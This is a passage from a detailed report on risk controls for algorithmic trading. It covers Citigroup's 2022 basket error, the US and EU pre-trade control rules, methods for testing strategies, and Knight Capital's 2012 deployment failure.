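| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

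Citigroup's algorithm was spreading the orders over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after trading began. That was still 24 times the intended sale. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

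The existing hard blocks applied to each stock separately. With a limit of $2 billion a stock, an evenly spread basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without triggering any of them. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of whole baskets since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the bank had never installed it in London. The FCA concluded that this block would have stopped the entire basket. Its limit was 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so even a very loose limit on the total would have worked.

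The second missing block was a hard limit on order size, set at 95% of the stock's average daily volume. Citigroup applied it to orders that went directly to the market, but not to those that went through its algorithms. The FCA found that this limit, too, would have cancelled every order in the basket.

Some of the later controls worked well. The PRA's notice records 234 suspension alerts for excessive message rates, so message-rate limits seem to account for nearly all of the 242 suspended orders. Another control, which suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved a set distance since the order arrived, caught only eight orders. Staff had widened that distance from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed the change afterwards. An expiry date would have forced someone to review it.

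Within two weeks Citigroup had added the $4 billion basket block and the daily-volume block in London, returned the price limit to 5%, and cut the single-stock limit from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower single-stock limit would not have been enough by itself, because 349 stocks at $250 million each still add up to $87 billion.

This was a typing error on a manual order, not a fault in a high-frequency strategy, but it is relevant because a person approved the order. The trader looked at the value field, the warnings and the final confirmation, and let the whole basket through each time, while automatic controls stopped or suspended all but $24.6 billion of it. A firm that replaces human approval with well-chosen hard blocks may therefore lose less protection than it seems.

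A limit's effectiveness also depends on who can change it and on what staff do after it blocks an order. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum value in a quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Of these changes, 31 were increases. In May 2018, the bank was due to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, and the exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its €20 million limit. Staff at first saw only that the purchase had been rejected. They hurriedly split it in two to get around the limit and got 2 million shares' worth into the closing auction, with no sale to offset it. This pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

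### Where the check has to sit

In May 2021 a client sent Citigroup an order to execute by algorithm, and the bank's systems began generating child orders for it at about 600 a second. They had generated 1,066,493 by the time support staff cancelled the parent order. At a steady rate, that would have taken about half an hour. The exchange noticed a problem only 18 minutes before the orders stopped.

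According to the PRA's notice, the fault came from a change made in January. The business had asked technologists to switch off some checks in the order router, the last program before the exchange, because an upstream system already performed them. A software bug caused the change to also switch off the router's duplicate check on child orders, along with checks on price and volume.

At least one full set of checks has to come after the last program that can create, split or alter an order, because a check can catch only what exists when it runs. An upstream check sees the parent order, which was fine here, but the million child orders came later in the chain. The request therefore sounds reasonable as a way to save time, but the later check isn't a repeat of the earlier one. In 2012, Knight Capital lacked adequate limits at this later stage.

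The final check must also not share faults with the strategy, and a shared price feed is as dangerous as a shared position record. In 2022, a missing feed at Citigroup made both the field the trader relied on and the warning about the basket's value unreliable. Separate code and a separate source of prices help, as does giving control of the limits to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the strategy. However, two data sources will sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong, and the check will then block good orders.

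The firm must also decide what the check does when its data is missing. Citigroup's basket check warned the trader that it could not find a value, but let the trader continue. A hard block that rejects any order it cannot value would have been safer, though it would also stop legitimate trading whenever a data feed failed.

A disabled check is hard to notice because it raises no alerts, and a working system also raises none on a quiet day. Citigroup's monitoring staff missed the 2021 fault for this reason. One remedy is to repeat the tests with bad orders after every change, using a setup that keeps those orders from reaching the market.

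### The delay a check adds

A full set of checks in ordinary software typically adds one to several microseconds of delay. Firms can also build the checks into a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. The chip makes many comparisons at once and typically needs tens to a few hundred nanoseconds.

Both delays matter to the fastest firms at Deutsche Börse, which have at most 43 nanoseconds for their own equipment, but not to a broker who is spending a day selling shares for a fund. A 100-nanosecond check that began when the market signal arrived would put such a firm behind its rivals. To avoid this, the firm could prepare an order in advance, check it against every limit and hold it ready. When the signal came, the hardware would only have to confirm that the approval was still valid. The approval would be slightly out of date by then, so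 the firm would need to reserve room under its limits for every order it might release.

Firms are tempted to drop checks. Suppose that removing one earns a firm an extra $6,000 a day but lets through a $20 million malfunction every 4,000 trading days, or about 16 years. The malfunctions cost an average of $5,000 a day, so removing the check appears to gain the firm $1,000 a day. The firm would probably look more profitable than its careful competitors for years, and they would be under pressure to copy it.

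Brokers faced the same pressure from their customers. A trading firm that is not a member of an exchange can send orders under a broker's identification. Before 2010, some brokers let customers do this without checking the orders themselves, a practice known as naked access. These brokers were responsible for orders they could not stop, but if they insisted on checking them, they risked losing their fastest customers to brokers that did not. The research firm Aite Group estimated in 2009 that naked access accounted for 38% of US share trading.

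### What the Market Access Rule and RTS 6 require

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) moved to end naked access in January 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) proposed that any broker that had direct access to an exchange, or gave customers such access, must maintain risk controls. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule that November. *Market Access*, guidance from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, quotes the rule's purpose as protecting other market participants and the stability of the financial system as well as the broker.

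The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) puts the financial controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer may also run its own checks, but they cannot replace the broker's. Because every broker must run checks, none can win business by skipping them, so brokers compete more on how fast they run them. A high-frequency firm that is itself a registered broker can still connect directly to the exchange, using its own controls. The rule requires that firm to run checks, but no second company checks its orders before they reach the exchange.

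RTS 6 has a similar provision for brokers. A customer's orders must always pass through pre-trade controls that the broker sets and that are separate from the customer's own. The broker may use controls supplied by an exchange or another company, but only the broker may change the limits, and it stays responsible for whether the controls work.

| Control | Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
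| Price | Reject orders outside appropriate price parameters | Price collars for single orders and over a period |
| Size and value | Reject orders above appropriate size parameters | Separate maximums for value and volume |
| Duplicates | Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
| Message rate | Not named | Maximum number of messages |
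| Position | No separate limit, but capital thresholds by security where appropriate | Limits on exposure by instrument, trader or desk where appropriate |
| Capital | Thresholds for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit limits based on the firm's capital |

Under RTS 6, a strategy that reaches the repeated-execution limit stays off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. The Market Access Rule places more emphasis on senior responsibility, requiring the broker to review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify annually that they comply.

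Neither rule sets a number for any of these limits. The American rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls, and RTS 6 refers to "uncommonly large" orders. Fixed numbers would make little sense across thousands of products and firms of every size, but under such vague wording a firm can have a control in place that stops almost nothing. Regulators may discover this only after an accident. The FCA criticised Citigroup both for the missing basket block and for setting its $2 billion single-stock block too high to be effective.

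By December 2026 regulators had proposed peripheral changes to these rules. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), issued in June, would abolish the trade-through requirement, under which trading venues must guard against trades at worse prices than those displayed elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) notes that the proposal includes conforming amendments to the Market Access Rule. The 2011 text of that rule mentions the trade-through requirement only in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges, so the amendments probably will not change the controls themselves. Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) says changes could come in early 2027.

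The FCA's 2025 review of trading firms introduced no new rules, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The FCA later proposed moving RTS 7, the UK standard for trading venues, into its handbook, with a final policy due in the first half of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. The EU regulator's 2026 briefing does not amend RTS 6.

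### The futures regulator's change of course

The Market Access Rule covers securities such as shares, but not futures. The CFTC followed its 2013 concept release with a 2015 proposal, Regulation AT, which would have set detailed requirements for automated futures trading. Trading firms, the brokers that clear their trades and the exchanges would each have had to run pre-trade controls. Some firms that traded only their own money through direct connections would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. Firms would also have had to keep their source code and make it available to the regulator without a subpoena.

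Supporters could point out that three sets of controls give three chances to stop a bad order, and that a uniform minimum prevents firms from competing by weakening theirs. Investigators could use the source code to work out why a system had malfunctioned. The trading industry replied that detailed requirements would soon be out of date and that exchanges and brokers already ran many of the controls. It objected most strongly to the provisions on source code, because the code can be a trading firm's most valuable property and hackers might steal it from a government agency. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, opposed giving the agency access to the code without a subpoena.

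A revised version in 2016 required two layers of control instead of three and limited registration to firms trading an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. It also required the commission to approve any demand for source code, but the critics were still not satisfied. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and adopted three short Electronic Trading Risk Principles that December. These require an exchange to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions caused by electronic trading, to put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade controls, and to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions.

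The CFTC defended the principles by arguing that exchanges know their own markets and can adjust controls as technology changes, without waiting for a new federal rule. Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented, arguing that the principles largely asked exchanges to do what they were already doing. Exchanges also earn fees from the firms they have to restrain.

Under the principles, every electronic futures order gets at least one check outside the trading firm, which the Market Access Rule does not require when a firm is its own broker. A separate CFTC rule from 2012 requires clearing brokers to screen automated orders against risk limits. But the principles don't directly require the trading firm to run its own controls, even though the firm is often the only party that knows what a strategy was supposed to do. For example, an exchange could see that an order for 400 contracts was within the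 normal range, but not that the firm had intended to order 4.

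## Testing a strategy and approving it for live use

Before releasing a strategy, the firm has to test whether it works as intended, and someone has to decide that the evidence is good enough.

### Tests on code and on recorded markets

A unit test runs one small piece of code on an input and checks the result against a known answer. For the position record in the earlier example, an engineer would send in execution reports for 300 and 200 shares and check that the record showed 500. Another test might leave out the report of 200 shares and check that the software detected the gap when it compared its record with the exchange's. Each unit test takes a fraction of a second, so a firm can run thousands after every edit. They catch arithmetic errors and mishandled messages, but only in situations that somebody thought of. They also miss faults that appear only when pieces of code work together,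 such as when one piece counts in shares and the next in lots of 100.

A regression test reruns an old case after a change and checks that the answer is still the same. Engineers usually add one for each fault they fix, so that the fault cannot return unnoticed. Virtu Financial, for example, could have added a test for the special dividend it missed. But if the old answer was wrong, a regression test will preserve the mistake.

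Replay, often called backtesting, runs the whole strategy on recorded market data. It is by far the most common way to evaluate a strategy, according to *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's version, one program simulates the exchange, another resends the recorded orders at their original times, and the strategy trades alongside those orders. One recorded hour contained 86,615 messages. Replay can show whether the software keeps an accurate copy of the order book, how often it trades and whether it stays within its limits. Engineers can also replay the same day's data through the old and new versions of a strategy and check every order that differs.

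### Why a recorded market cannot react

Suppose that in the recording, sellers offered 400 shares at $10.02 and more at $10.04, and a pension fund then bought the 400. In the replay, the strategy buys them first. A simple simulator lets both buyers have the same 400 shares. A better one removes them from the book, so the fund pays $10.04. Neither simulator can show whether the fund would have paid the higher price, or whether the sellers would have raised their offers, because everyone who sent a later order in the recording was looking at a book in which the strategy had not traded. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) explains that the problem grows as the strategy trades more, because the simulated book moves further from the recorded one.

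Replaying recorded prices without adjusting them for the strategy's own trades can hide a dangerous kind of malfunction. Suppose a strategy buys 400 shares whenever the price rises by a cent, and each purchase pushes the price up by another cent. In a live market, it would keep buying until a limit stopped it. In the replay, a one-cent rise triggers only one purchase, and the strategy passes the test.

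How much this matters depends on the size of the strategy's orders. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) argues that replay is perfect for a strategy that sends no orders, and should be accurate for small orders if they barely affect what other traders do. In replays of S&P 500 futures, *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) describes this assumption as mild when the strategy accounted for 4.5% of trading volume and strained at 6.9%. These are judgements about one heavily traded product, and the acceptable share could be much lower for others.

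Researchers have measured how far large orders move real prices. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, use this standard formula:

price change = *Y* × *σ* × √(*Q*/*V*)

Here *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the day's trading volume, *σ* is the price's typical daily move, and *Y* is a constant of about 0.5. If a share typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves its price by 0.5 × 2% × 0.1, or 0.1%. On a $10 share that is one cent. A strategy expected to earn two cents a share would lose a good part of its profit, and a simple replay would not show that loss.

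Replay can be wrong for other reasons too. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) compared backtests of 14 AI trading methods with paper trading, which uses live prices but pretend money, over the same period from June to September 2026. Returns from the two tests differed by an average of 6.25 percentage points, and by 26.42 points for a method named Qwen. Paper trades do not move real prices, so market impact probably does not explain the gap. Differences between intended and simulated trades did not fully explain it either, since methods with larger differences did not reliably have larger gaps. The comparison measured profit, not malfunctions, but a firm whose backtest does not reproduce a strategy's returns should also doubt that it reproduces the strategy's behaviour.

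### Simulated markets

In a simulated market, other traders can respond to the strategy being tested. Balch and colleagues fill theirs with hundreds of simple programs that place partly random orders. Engineers might catch a strategy that chases price rises it caused itself, and they can create market conditions that have never occurred. However, Balch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure the simulated traders behave like real ones.

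A newer approach trains a neural network on recorded order messages until it can generate realistic new ones. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five such models on five Nasdaq stocks. In each simulated market, they split a large order into 100 smaller ones and submitted them, then repeated the run with those orders hidden from the model. The difference between the two runs shows the model's reaction to the orders, apart from the mechanical effect of removing shares from the order book.

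The large order moved prices measurably in all 25 combinations of model and stock, although nobody had trained the models to do this. In real markets, an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far, but in the models it moved the price between 2.4 and 5.4 times as far. Real prices also fall back by a third to a half after the buying stops, and Nigmatulin and colleagues found no such fall in the models. A strategy developed in one of these simulated markets might make too little use of large orders, or treat the price rise from its own buying as permanent.

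Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, programmed the market's reaction to trades by hand. Their simulator keeps a running total of recent buying and selling and lets its effect on the price fade over time. This reproduces both the shape of the price impact and the partial fall afterwards. They found that a strategy's profit became highly sensitive to the details of how it traded. Knowing this is probably more useful to a firm than a single profit figure, but the simulated market can react only in ways its designers anticipated.

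### Stress, volume and conformance tests

Stress tests put the strategy in bad conditions, such as a 10% price fall in one minute while one exchange stops trading and another's data arrives late. Engineers check that the strategy stays within its limits and that they can still switch it off. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that some firms invented their scenarios, others replayed past periods of market stress, and others did both. Replaying a crash tests the strategy against details that no one would think to invent. But replay is least reliable in a crash, because there are so few orders in the book that even a small trade by the strategy could have moved the price.

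A message-volume test checks whether the system can keep up with incoming messages. If it can process 50,000 messages a second but receives 60,000 a second for five seconds, it ends up 50,000 messages behind and is trading on prices that are a second old. A unit test would miss this delay because every calculation may still be correct.

Conformance tests connect the software to an exchange's test system to check that both interpret messages the same way. They might reveal, for example, that the unfilled part of an order stays in the book when the strategy's developers expected it to lapse. The tests do not check whether the strategy should have sent the order.

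Firms complained about these test systems when ESMA (2021) consulted them. Some said the systems were suitable only for conformance tests, connection tests, some stress tests and tests of simple algorithms. Others wanted more orders to trade against and real product names instead of invented ones. Certification tests sometimes required firms to build a special version of their software, so the version that passed was not the one they would use for live trading.

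### What RTS 6 requires

The European Commission made several of these tests compulsory in RTS 6. The table follows the UK version, last updated on 23 October 2025.

| Article | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Before deployment or a substantial update, test that the algorithm does not behave in an unintended way or contribute to disorderly trading, works in stressed markets and can be switched off where necessary; have a person designated by senior management authorise it |
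| 6 | Run conformance tests before deployment or a material update, when first connecting through another firm, and after material changes to the exchange's systems |
| 7 | Test behaviour in an environment separate from live trading, and keep full responsibility even if someone else supplies that environment |
| 8 | Before deployment, set limits on the number of products and exchanges, the price, value and number of orders, and the strategy's positions |
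| 9 | Assess its own systems, governance and compliance every year |
| 10 | As part of that assessment, test with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months |
| 11 | Have a designated person review each material change before it goes live, in a depth that matches the size of the change |

RTS 6 doesn't specify how many scenarios a firm must test or how realistic its simulated market has to be. Only Article 10 sets numerical thresholds, and these can be lower than the volumes a firm has already handled. If a firm's busiest day in March brought 100 million messages, but its busiest day from July to December brought 30 million, in December it has to test with only 60 million, twice the later peak. Some firms told ESMA that they wanted to choose the period themselves, and gave the volatile markets of early 2020 as an example.

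Article 10 also does not specify whether the peak is per day or per second. A firm that doubled a daily peak of 40 million messages and spread the total evenly over 6.5 hours would test its system at about 3,400 messages a second, which might be far below a real burst. On trading volume, ESMA acknowledges in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that testing the full cycle from order to settlement records is complex, and asks for a reasonable level of assurance.

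Most firms that responded in 2021 thought the testing rules were adequate. They often argued that algorithmic firms had caused no major problems during the pandemic's market turmoil. This is evidence from only one crisis, and Citigroup's mistaken basket came about seven months after ESMA published its report.

### Who approves a strategy

The people who test and approve a strategy need to know what it should do so that they can recognise unintended behaviour. They can find this in the inventories described earlier, which record each algorithm's purpose and owner. Some firms in the FCA's review also recorded each algorithm's risk limits there.

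The firm has to decide what counts as one strategy. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective and produces observable behaviour. Its briefing warns that some firms may treat trading in many products and exchanges as a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands. If a strategy is defined that broadly, a test in one market could seem to cover markets where the software behaves differently. With thousands of strategies, nobody could review each one properly, and supervisors would struggle to trace bad behaviour to its source.

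Developers should not be the only people who test their own code. One suggestion in the 2021 consultation was a dedicated testing team, because a developer who misunderstands a requirement will write both the code and the test to match the misunderstanding. Compliance staff at some of the firms the FCA reviewed questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave in the market, but at others they knew too little about the technology to do so.

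The person who signs off can check that the tests covered the exact version going live, ask about every failure, and confirm that the limits are in place, but usually cannot check the code line by line. Requiring a signature gives one person the power to refuse and a reason to ask for evidence, although the signature is not evidence that the software works. Article 5 also requires a record of what each material change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

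### When small changes add up

RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial change but does not define one. ESMA's briefing fills this gap with a broad definition covering any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. It suggests that firms consider retesting after changes to:

- the rules for price, timing or quantity
- order types or routing
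- the products or exchanges the algorithm trades
- risk limits, alerts or the kill function, which cancels open orders and blocks new ones
- data feeds, suppliers or connections
- machine-learning components, including retraining them

Read literally, the definition covers almost any edit to the code, so firms still have to decide which changes count as material. Most firms in the FCA's review had written definitions. Some also checked past changes for material ones that staff had wrongly classed as minor. This seems sensible, since a developer in a hurry has an incentive to call a change minor.

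A series of minor changes can also add up to a major one. Suppose a firm retests a strategy only when a setting changes by more than 5% from its current value, and a trader raises the order size by 4% every month. After a year the orders are 60% larger, and nobody has tested the strategy at that size. The firm can prevent this by measuring each change from the last version it tested. The second increase would then bring the total to 8.2% and trigger a test.

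A machine-learning model that retrains every night is harder to test and approve, because its behaviour may change 250 times a year while its code stays the same. A full round of tests and approvals each time would be impractical. The firm could instead run every new version on a fixed set of market situations and block it if its orders differ too much from those of the last approved version. This would catch gradual drift, but not a change that appears only in situations outside the set.

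### The FCA's review of ten firms

For its August 2025 review, the FCA chose a mix of large, medium and small firms. It read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, asked for more data, and met the firms to discuss particular areas. It found that self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018.

Firms released algorithms slowly and in phases. Some began with small pilot trades in the live market and examined them closely. Many reviewed an algorithm entering a new market as fully as a newly developed one, even if they had used it elsewhere for years. This is a good precaution because a new exchange may have different order types, price steps and trading patterns, any of which could make an old assumption wrong.

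A pilot is the only one of these tests in which real traders can react to real orders. But its orders are small, and by the square-root formula, an order one hundredth of the full size has one tenth of the impact. If the full order would move the price by 0.1%, the pilot order would move it by 0.01%, while the price may easily move 0.1% for other reasons during the trade. By the sample-size rule that Nigmatulin and colleagues use, the firm would need about 900 pilot purchases and 900 pilot sales to measure the effect clearly. A few pilot trades can reveal incorrect quantities or missing reports, but they cannot show what will happen at full size.

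The review also found weaknesses. Simulation testing at some firms was unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. Some firms had outdated policies or no written testing procedures, and some used algorithms from outside suppliers without a good understanding of how the suppliers had developed them. At some firms, staff looked for the risk of market abuse mainly after trading rather than during testing.

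The review provides limited evidence about reliability. It covered only ten firms, and the FCA does not explain how it chose them. The FCA reports what "some" or "many" firms did without giving numbers, and it relied heavily on documents the firms had written about themselves. It also gives no malfunction rates, so the review cannot show whether the firms with better testing had fewer accidents. The FCA's follow-up appears modest so far. It had required attestations, or formal confirmations of progress, from two firms and had made no further data requests since the review, according to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its response to a freedom of information request that September.

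### The European briefing and AI

ESMA's briefing of February 2026 clarified that trading counts as algorithmic if a program sets an order's price, size or timing, even when a person authorises every order. A firm therefore cannot avoid the testing rules by having a person approve each order. The briefing resulted partly from a Europe-wide check on pre-trade controls, carried out after Citigroup's basket set off the 2022 crash in Nordic shares.

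According to the briefing, reprinted in regalert.today's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), firms should also test the pre-trade controls themselves before first use, after major changes to a control's algorithm, and after any incident or market change that suggests the controls may no longer work. ESMA considers it good practice to test them after every other adjustment as well.

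Neither RTS 6 nor the EU law behind it specifically addresses AI, so ESMA applies the existing duties to it. Firms should cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment. Compliance staff must already have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The briefing does not specify how detailed the explanation has to be. A firm can usually describe what data a neural network uses and what it predicts, but may have no good explanation for a particular prediction.

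ESMA pays particular attention to firms that use AI to produce a trading signal, such as a price forecast, which conventional software then turns into orders, often with no human intervention. The rules may not fully cover this arrangement, because most of Article 5's testing requirements apply only to algorithms that lead to order execution, and a firm might argue that its forecasting model does not. ESMA interprets algorithmic trading broadly, to include machine-learning models that influence an order's details. ESMA also asks firms to consider the full range of signals a model might produce when they set their pre-trade limits, which can block an absurd order even if nobody can explain the forecast behind it.

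The EU's AI Act adds little for now. ESMA notes that the Act does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is open to annual review.

### Self-assessment and the chief executive's certificate

Under Article 9 of RTS 6, the firm's risk managers write an annual validation report on its algorithms, governance, emergency arrangements and compliance. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the report. Senior management approves it, and the firm must fix the deficiencies found. In 2021, ESMA proposed requiring the exercise only every two years but making firms send the result to their regulator. The 2026 briefing still describes the exercise as annual, and says firms should go through RTS 6 article by article, stating whether they comply with each one and why.

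The US Market Access Rule gives a broker's chief executive more responsibility by requiring them to certify both the broker's controls and its yearly review of them. The broker keeps this annual certificate in its records. A chief executive cannot check thousands of limits alone, so they are likely to ask the heads of technology and risk to certify their own areas first. This can make people look for problems they would otherwise have ignored, or each person may sign in reliance on the signature of the person below them. The certificate's wording can also be defective, as Knight Capital's was.

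Critics see much of this as paperwork. In the 2021 consultation, a slight majority of the firms that responded opposed a standard format for self-assessments, arguing that nobody had shown the existing ones to be inadequate and that a single format would not suit every business. ICMA, a trade body, made a similar case for bond markets in its *Reply form for the Consultation Paper* and wanted firms to send assessments to regulators only on request. A stronger criticism is that firms assess themselves. A firm can report that it has a testing procedure without showing that the procedure finds faults, and one that releases code every week will change its software about 50 times between assessments.

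Supporters answer that firms miss gaps when they aren't required to look for them. CFA Institute (2021), which represents investment professionals, backed sending the assessments to regulators. The FCA's review offers some support for this. A few of the assessments skipped parts of RTS 6, such as those on outsourced technology and compliance training, and the regulator could see the omissions because the rules set out what the assessment must cover. Where external auditors reviewed the assessments, they often recommended improvements, and the firms tracked their progress in making them.

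Citigroup's experience suggests that a self-assessment is much more useful when it includes test results. RTS 6 had applied since January 2018, yet in May 2022 the bank's London desk still had no limit on the total value of a basket. If an assessor had asked whether the desk had a maximum order value, the desk could truthfully have said yes, because it had a $2 billion block on each stock. Entering an absurdly large basket in a test system would have shown how much of it the controls let through.

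## Releasing new code and the Knight Capital loss of 2012

After a strategy passes its tests, the firm still has to install it on the machines that trade. If one machine runs a different version, the tests and the approval do not cover the orders it sends. Knight Capital, an American broker and market maker, lost more than $460 million this way on the morning of 1 August 2012.

### How a careful release works

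An order router is a program that splits parent orders into child orders and sends them to exchanges. Suppose a firm runs its order router on eight servers and wants to install a new version on all of them.

Engineers first delete any code the firm no longer uses, because unused code can break when they change the code around it and don't test the result. They also retire the setting that switched the old code on and give the new feature its own setting.

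The firm then installs the new version on one server, and on the others over the following days. FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015), a voluntary industry guide, suggests releasing some changes in phases because this limits the risk and makes the changes easier to undo. It also recommends giving every version a unique identifier. After each phase, someone other than the installer checks the work. A program can check more dependably than a person by comparing the files on all eight servers with the approved version and preventing trading from starting if any differ.

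Next, the firm sends small live orders, which are informative only if they use the new feature and reach every server. FIA recommends releasing substantive changes with restricted risk limits and limited market access until both support staff and traders have confirmed that the software works. In the preamble to RTS 6, the European Commission similarly calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring of newly released algorithms, even those that have already succeeded on another exchange.

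Finally, the firm needs a plan for when staff cannot confirm that a change works. FIA suggests either returning the whole system to its earlier stable state or switching off the doubtful part. The firm should rehearse this before the release, because undoing a change also changes a live system. Urgent repairs are especially risky because staff make them under pressure and may want to skip the checks. FIA accepts that firms will sometimes skip checks, but wants them to have a clear process for deciding when.

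Some of this advice was available before Knight's loss. FIA's *electronic trading* page lists recommendations on software development and change management from March 2012, five months earlier. Representatives of a dozen trading firms developed them, according to Finextra's *FIA bodies issue recommendations for software development and change management*.

### Knight's unused code

The fullest public account of the loss is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares, and its order router, SMARS, accounted for about 1% or more. The router still contained code for a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. An order could still activate the feature if it carried a particular flag, a field set to "yes" or "no".

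Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded so far. For a parent order of 300 shares, it might send three child orders of 100 shares, one after another, and stop when the counter reached 300. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. After the move, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, but nobody retested it. ESMA's 2026 briefing lists changes to the logic that slices up orders among those that may call for a retest, so a firm following it would probably have considered one.

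In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange prepared a programme to give small investors better prices. The SEC approved it on 3 July, and it was due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new router code to handle orders for the programme and planned to delete Power Peg in the same release. It also reused Power Peg's flag to switch on the new feature. A flagged order would therefore use the new programme on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

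Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

Knight released the code in stages, but this probably could not have revealed the mistake, because the exchange's programme had not started and customers had no reason to send orders carrying the flag. The new feature seems to have received its first real orders on the morning of 1 August, when Power Peg also seems to have received its first orders since Knight stopped using it.

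### The morning of 1 August

The first warning came at about 8:01, when some pre-market orders reached the router and one of Knight's internal systems began sending staff automatic emails. The emails mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, though the word "disabled" might have reassured anyone who did.

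When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the completions but did not report them to the router.

Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight bought and sold more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks that it did not want. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, meaning that it had sold borrowed or unowned shares and would have to buy them back.

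Knight's orders also moved prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of trading and the price moved by more than 10%. These moves gave some other traders worse prices and others better ones.

At the open, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or send automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The router kept trading while the technology team looked for the cause.

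### Why removing the new code made things worse

At some point the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, points out in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that going back to the previous version is a natural response when a release has just caused a problem.

In this case the fault was in the old code, Power Peg. Uninstalling the new code, which was working, left Power Peg on all eight servers while flagged orders continued to arrive. If those orders were spread evenly across the servers, one in eight had been starting Power Peg before the change, and all of them did afterwards.

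The old version had been safe in July only because no orders carried the flag. To go back to it safely, Knight also had to stop sending flagged orders to the router. It could have done this without changing the servers by switching off the new feature upstream, where the system set the flag. That might not have stopped the orders Power Peg was already working on, so the team would still have had to disconnect the eighth server.

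A rehearsal with flagged orders could have revealed the danger. Engineers would have installed the new code in a test system, sent a flagged order, uninstalled the code and sent another. The old version would have kept buying after the second order was complete. Without flagged orders, the rehearsal would have made the old version look safe.

### What each missing control would have done

Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have prevented the loss. Using a new flag in 2012 would probably have prevented it too, because the old code on the eighth server would not have recognised the flag.

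A retest in 2005 could also have prevented the loss. If Knight had found and repaired the broken counter, the eighth server would still have mishandled the orders in 2012, but it would have stopped at the right number of shares. In the blog post *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, J. R. Varma considers the missing retest Knight's biggest failure and the missing second check perhaps the least serious. He argues that firms should test any code they leave in a system, even unused code. This is right in principle, but engineers have little reason to test a feature they never expect to run, so deleting it is more dependable.

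A second check of the installation would have prevented the loss if it had covered all eight servers. A colleague working from the technician's list might have confirmed seven and missed the same one. Allspaw doubts that reviews make software safe, and cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who led a committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's code in 1992. The committee found worrying gaps even though NASA was spending $100 million a year to maintain that code. But noticing that one server has the wrong version is much easier than finding a subtle fault in complex code, and an automatic comparison of the servers would very likely have caught the mistake.

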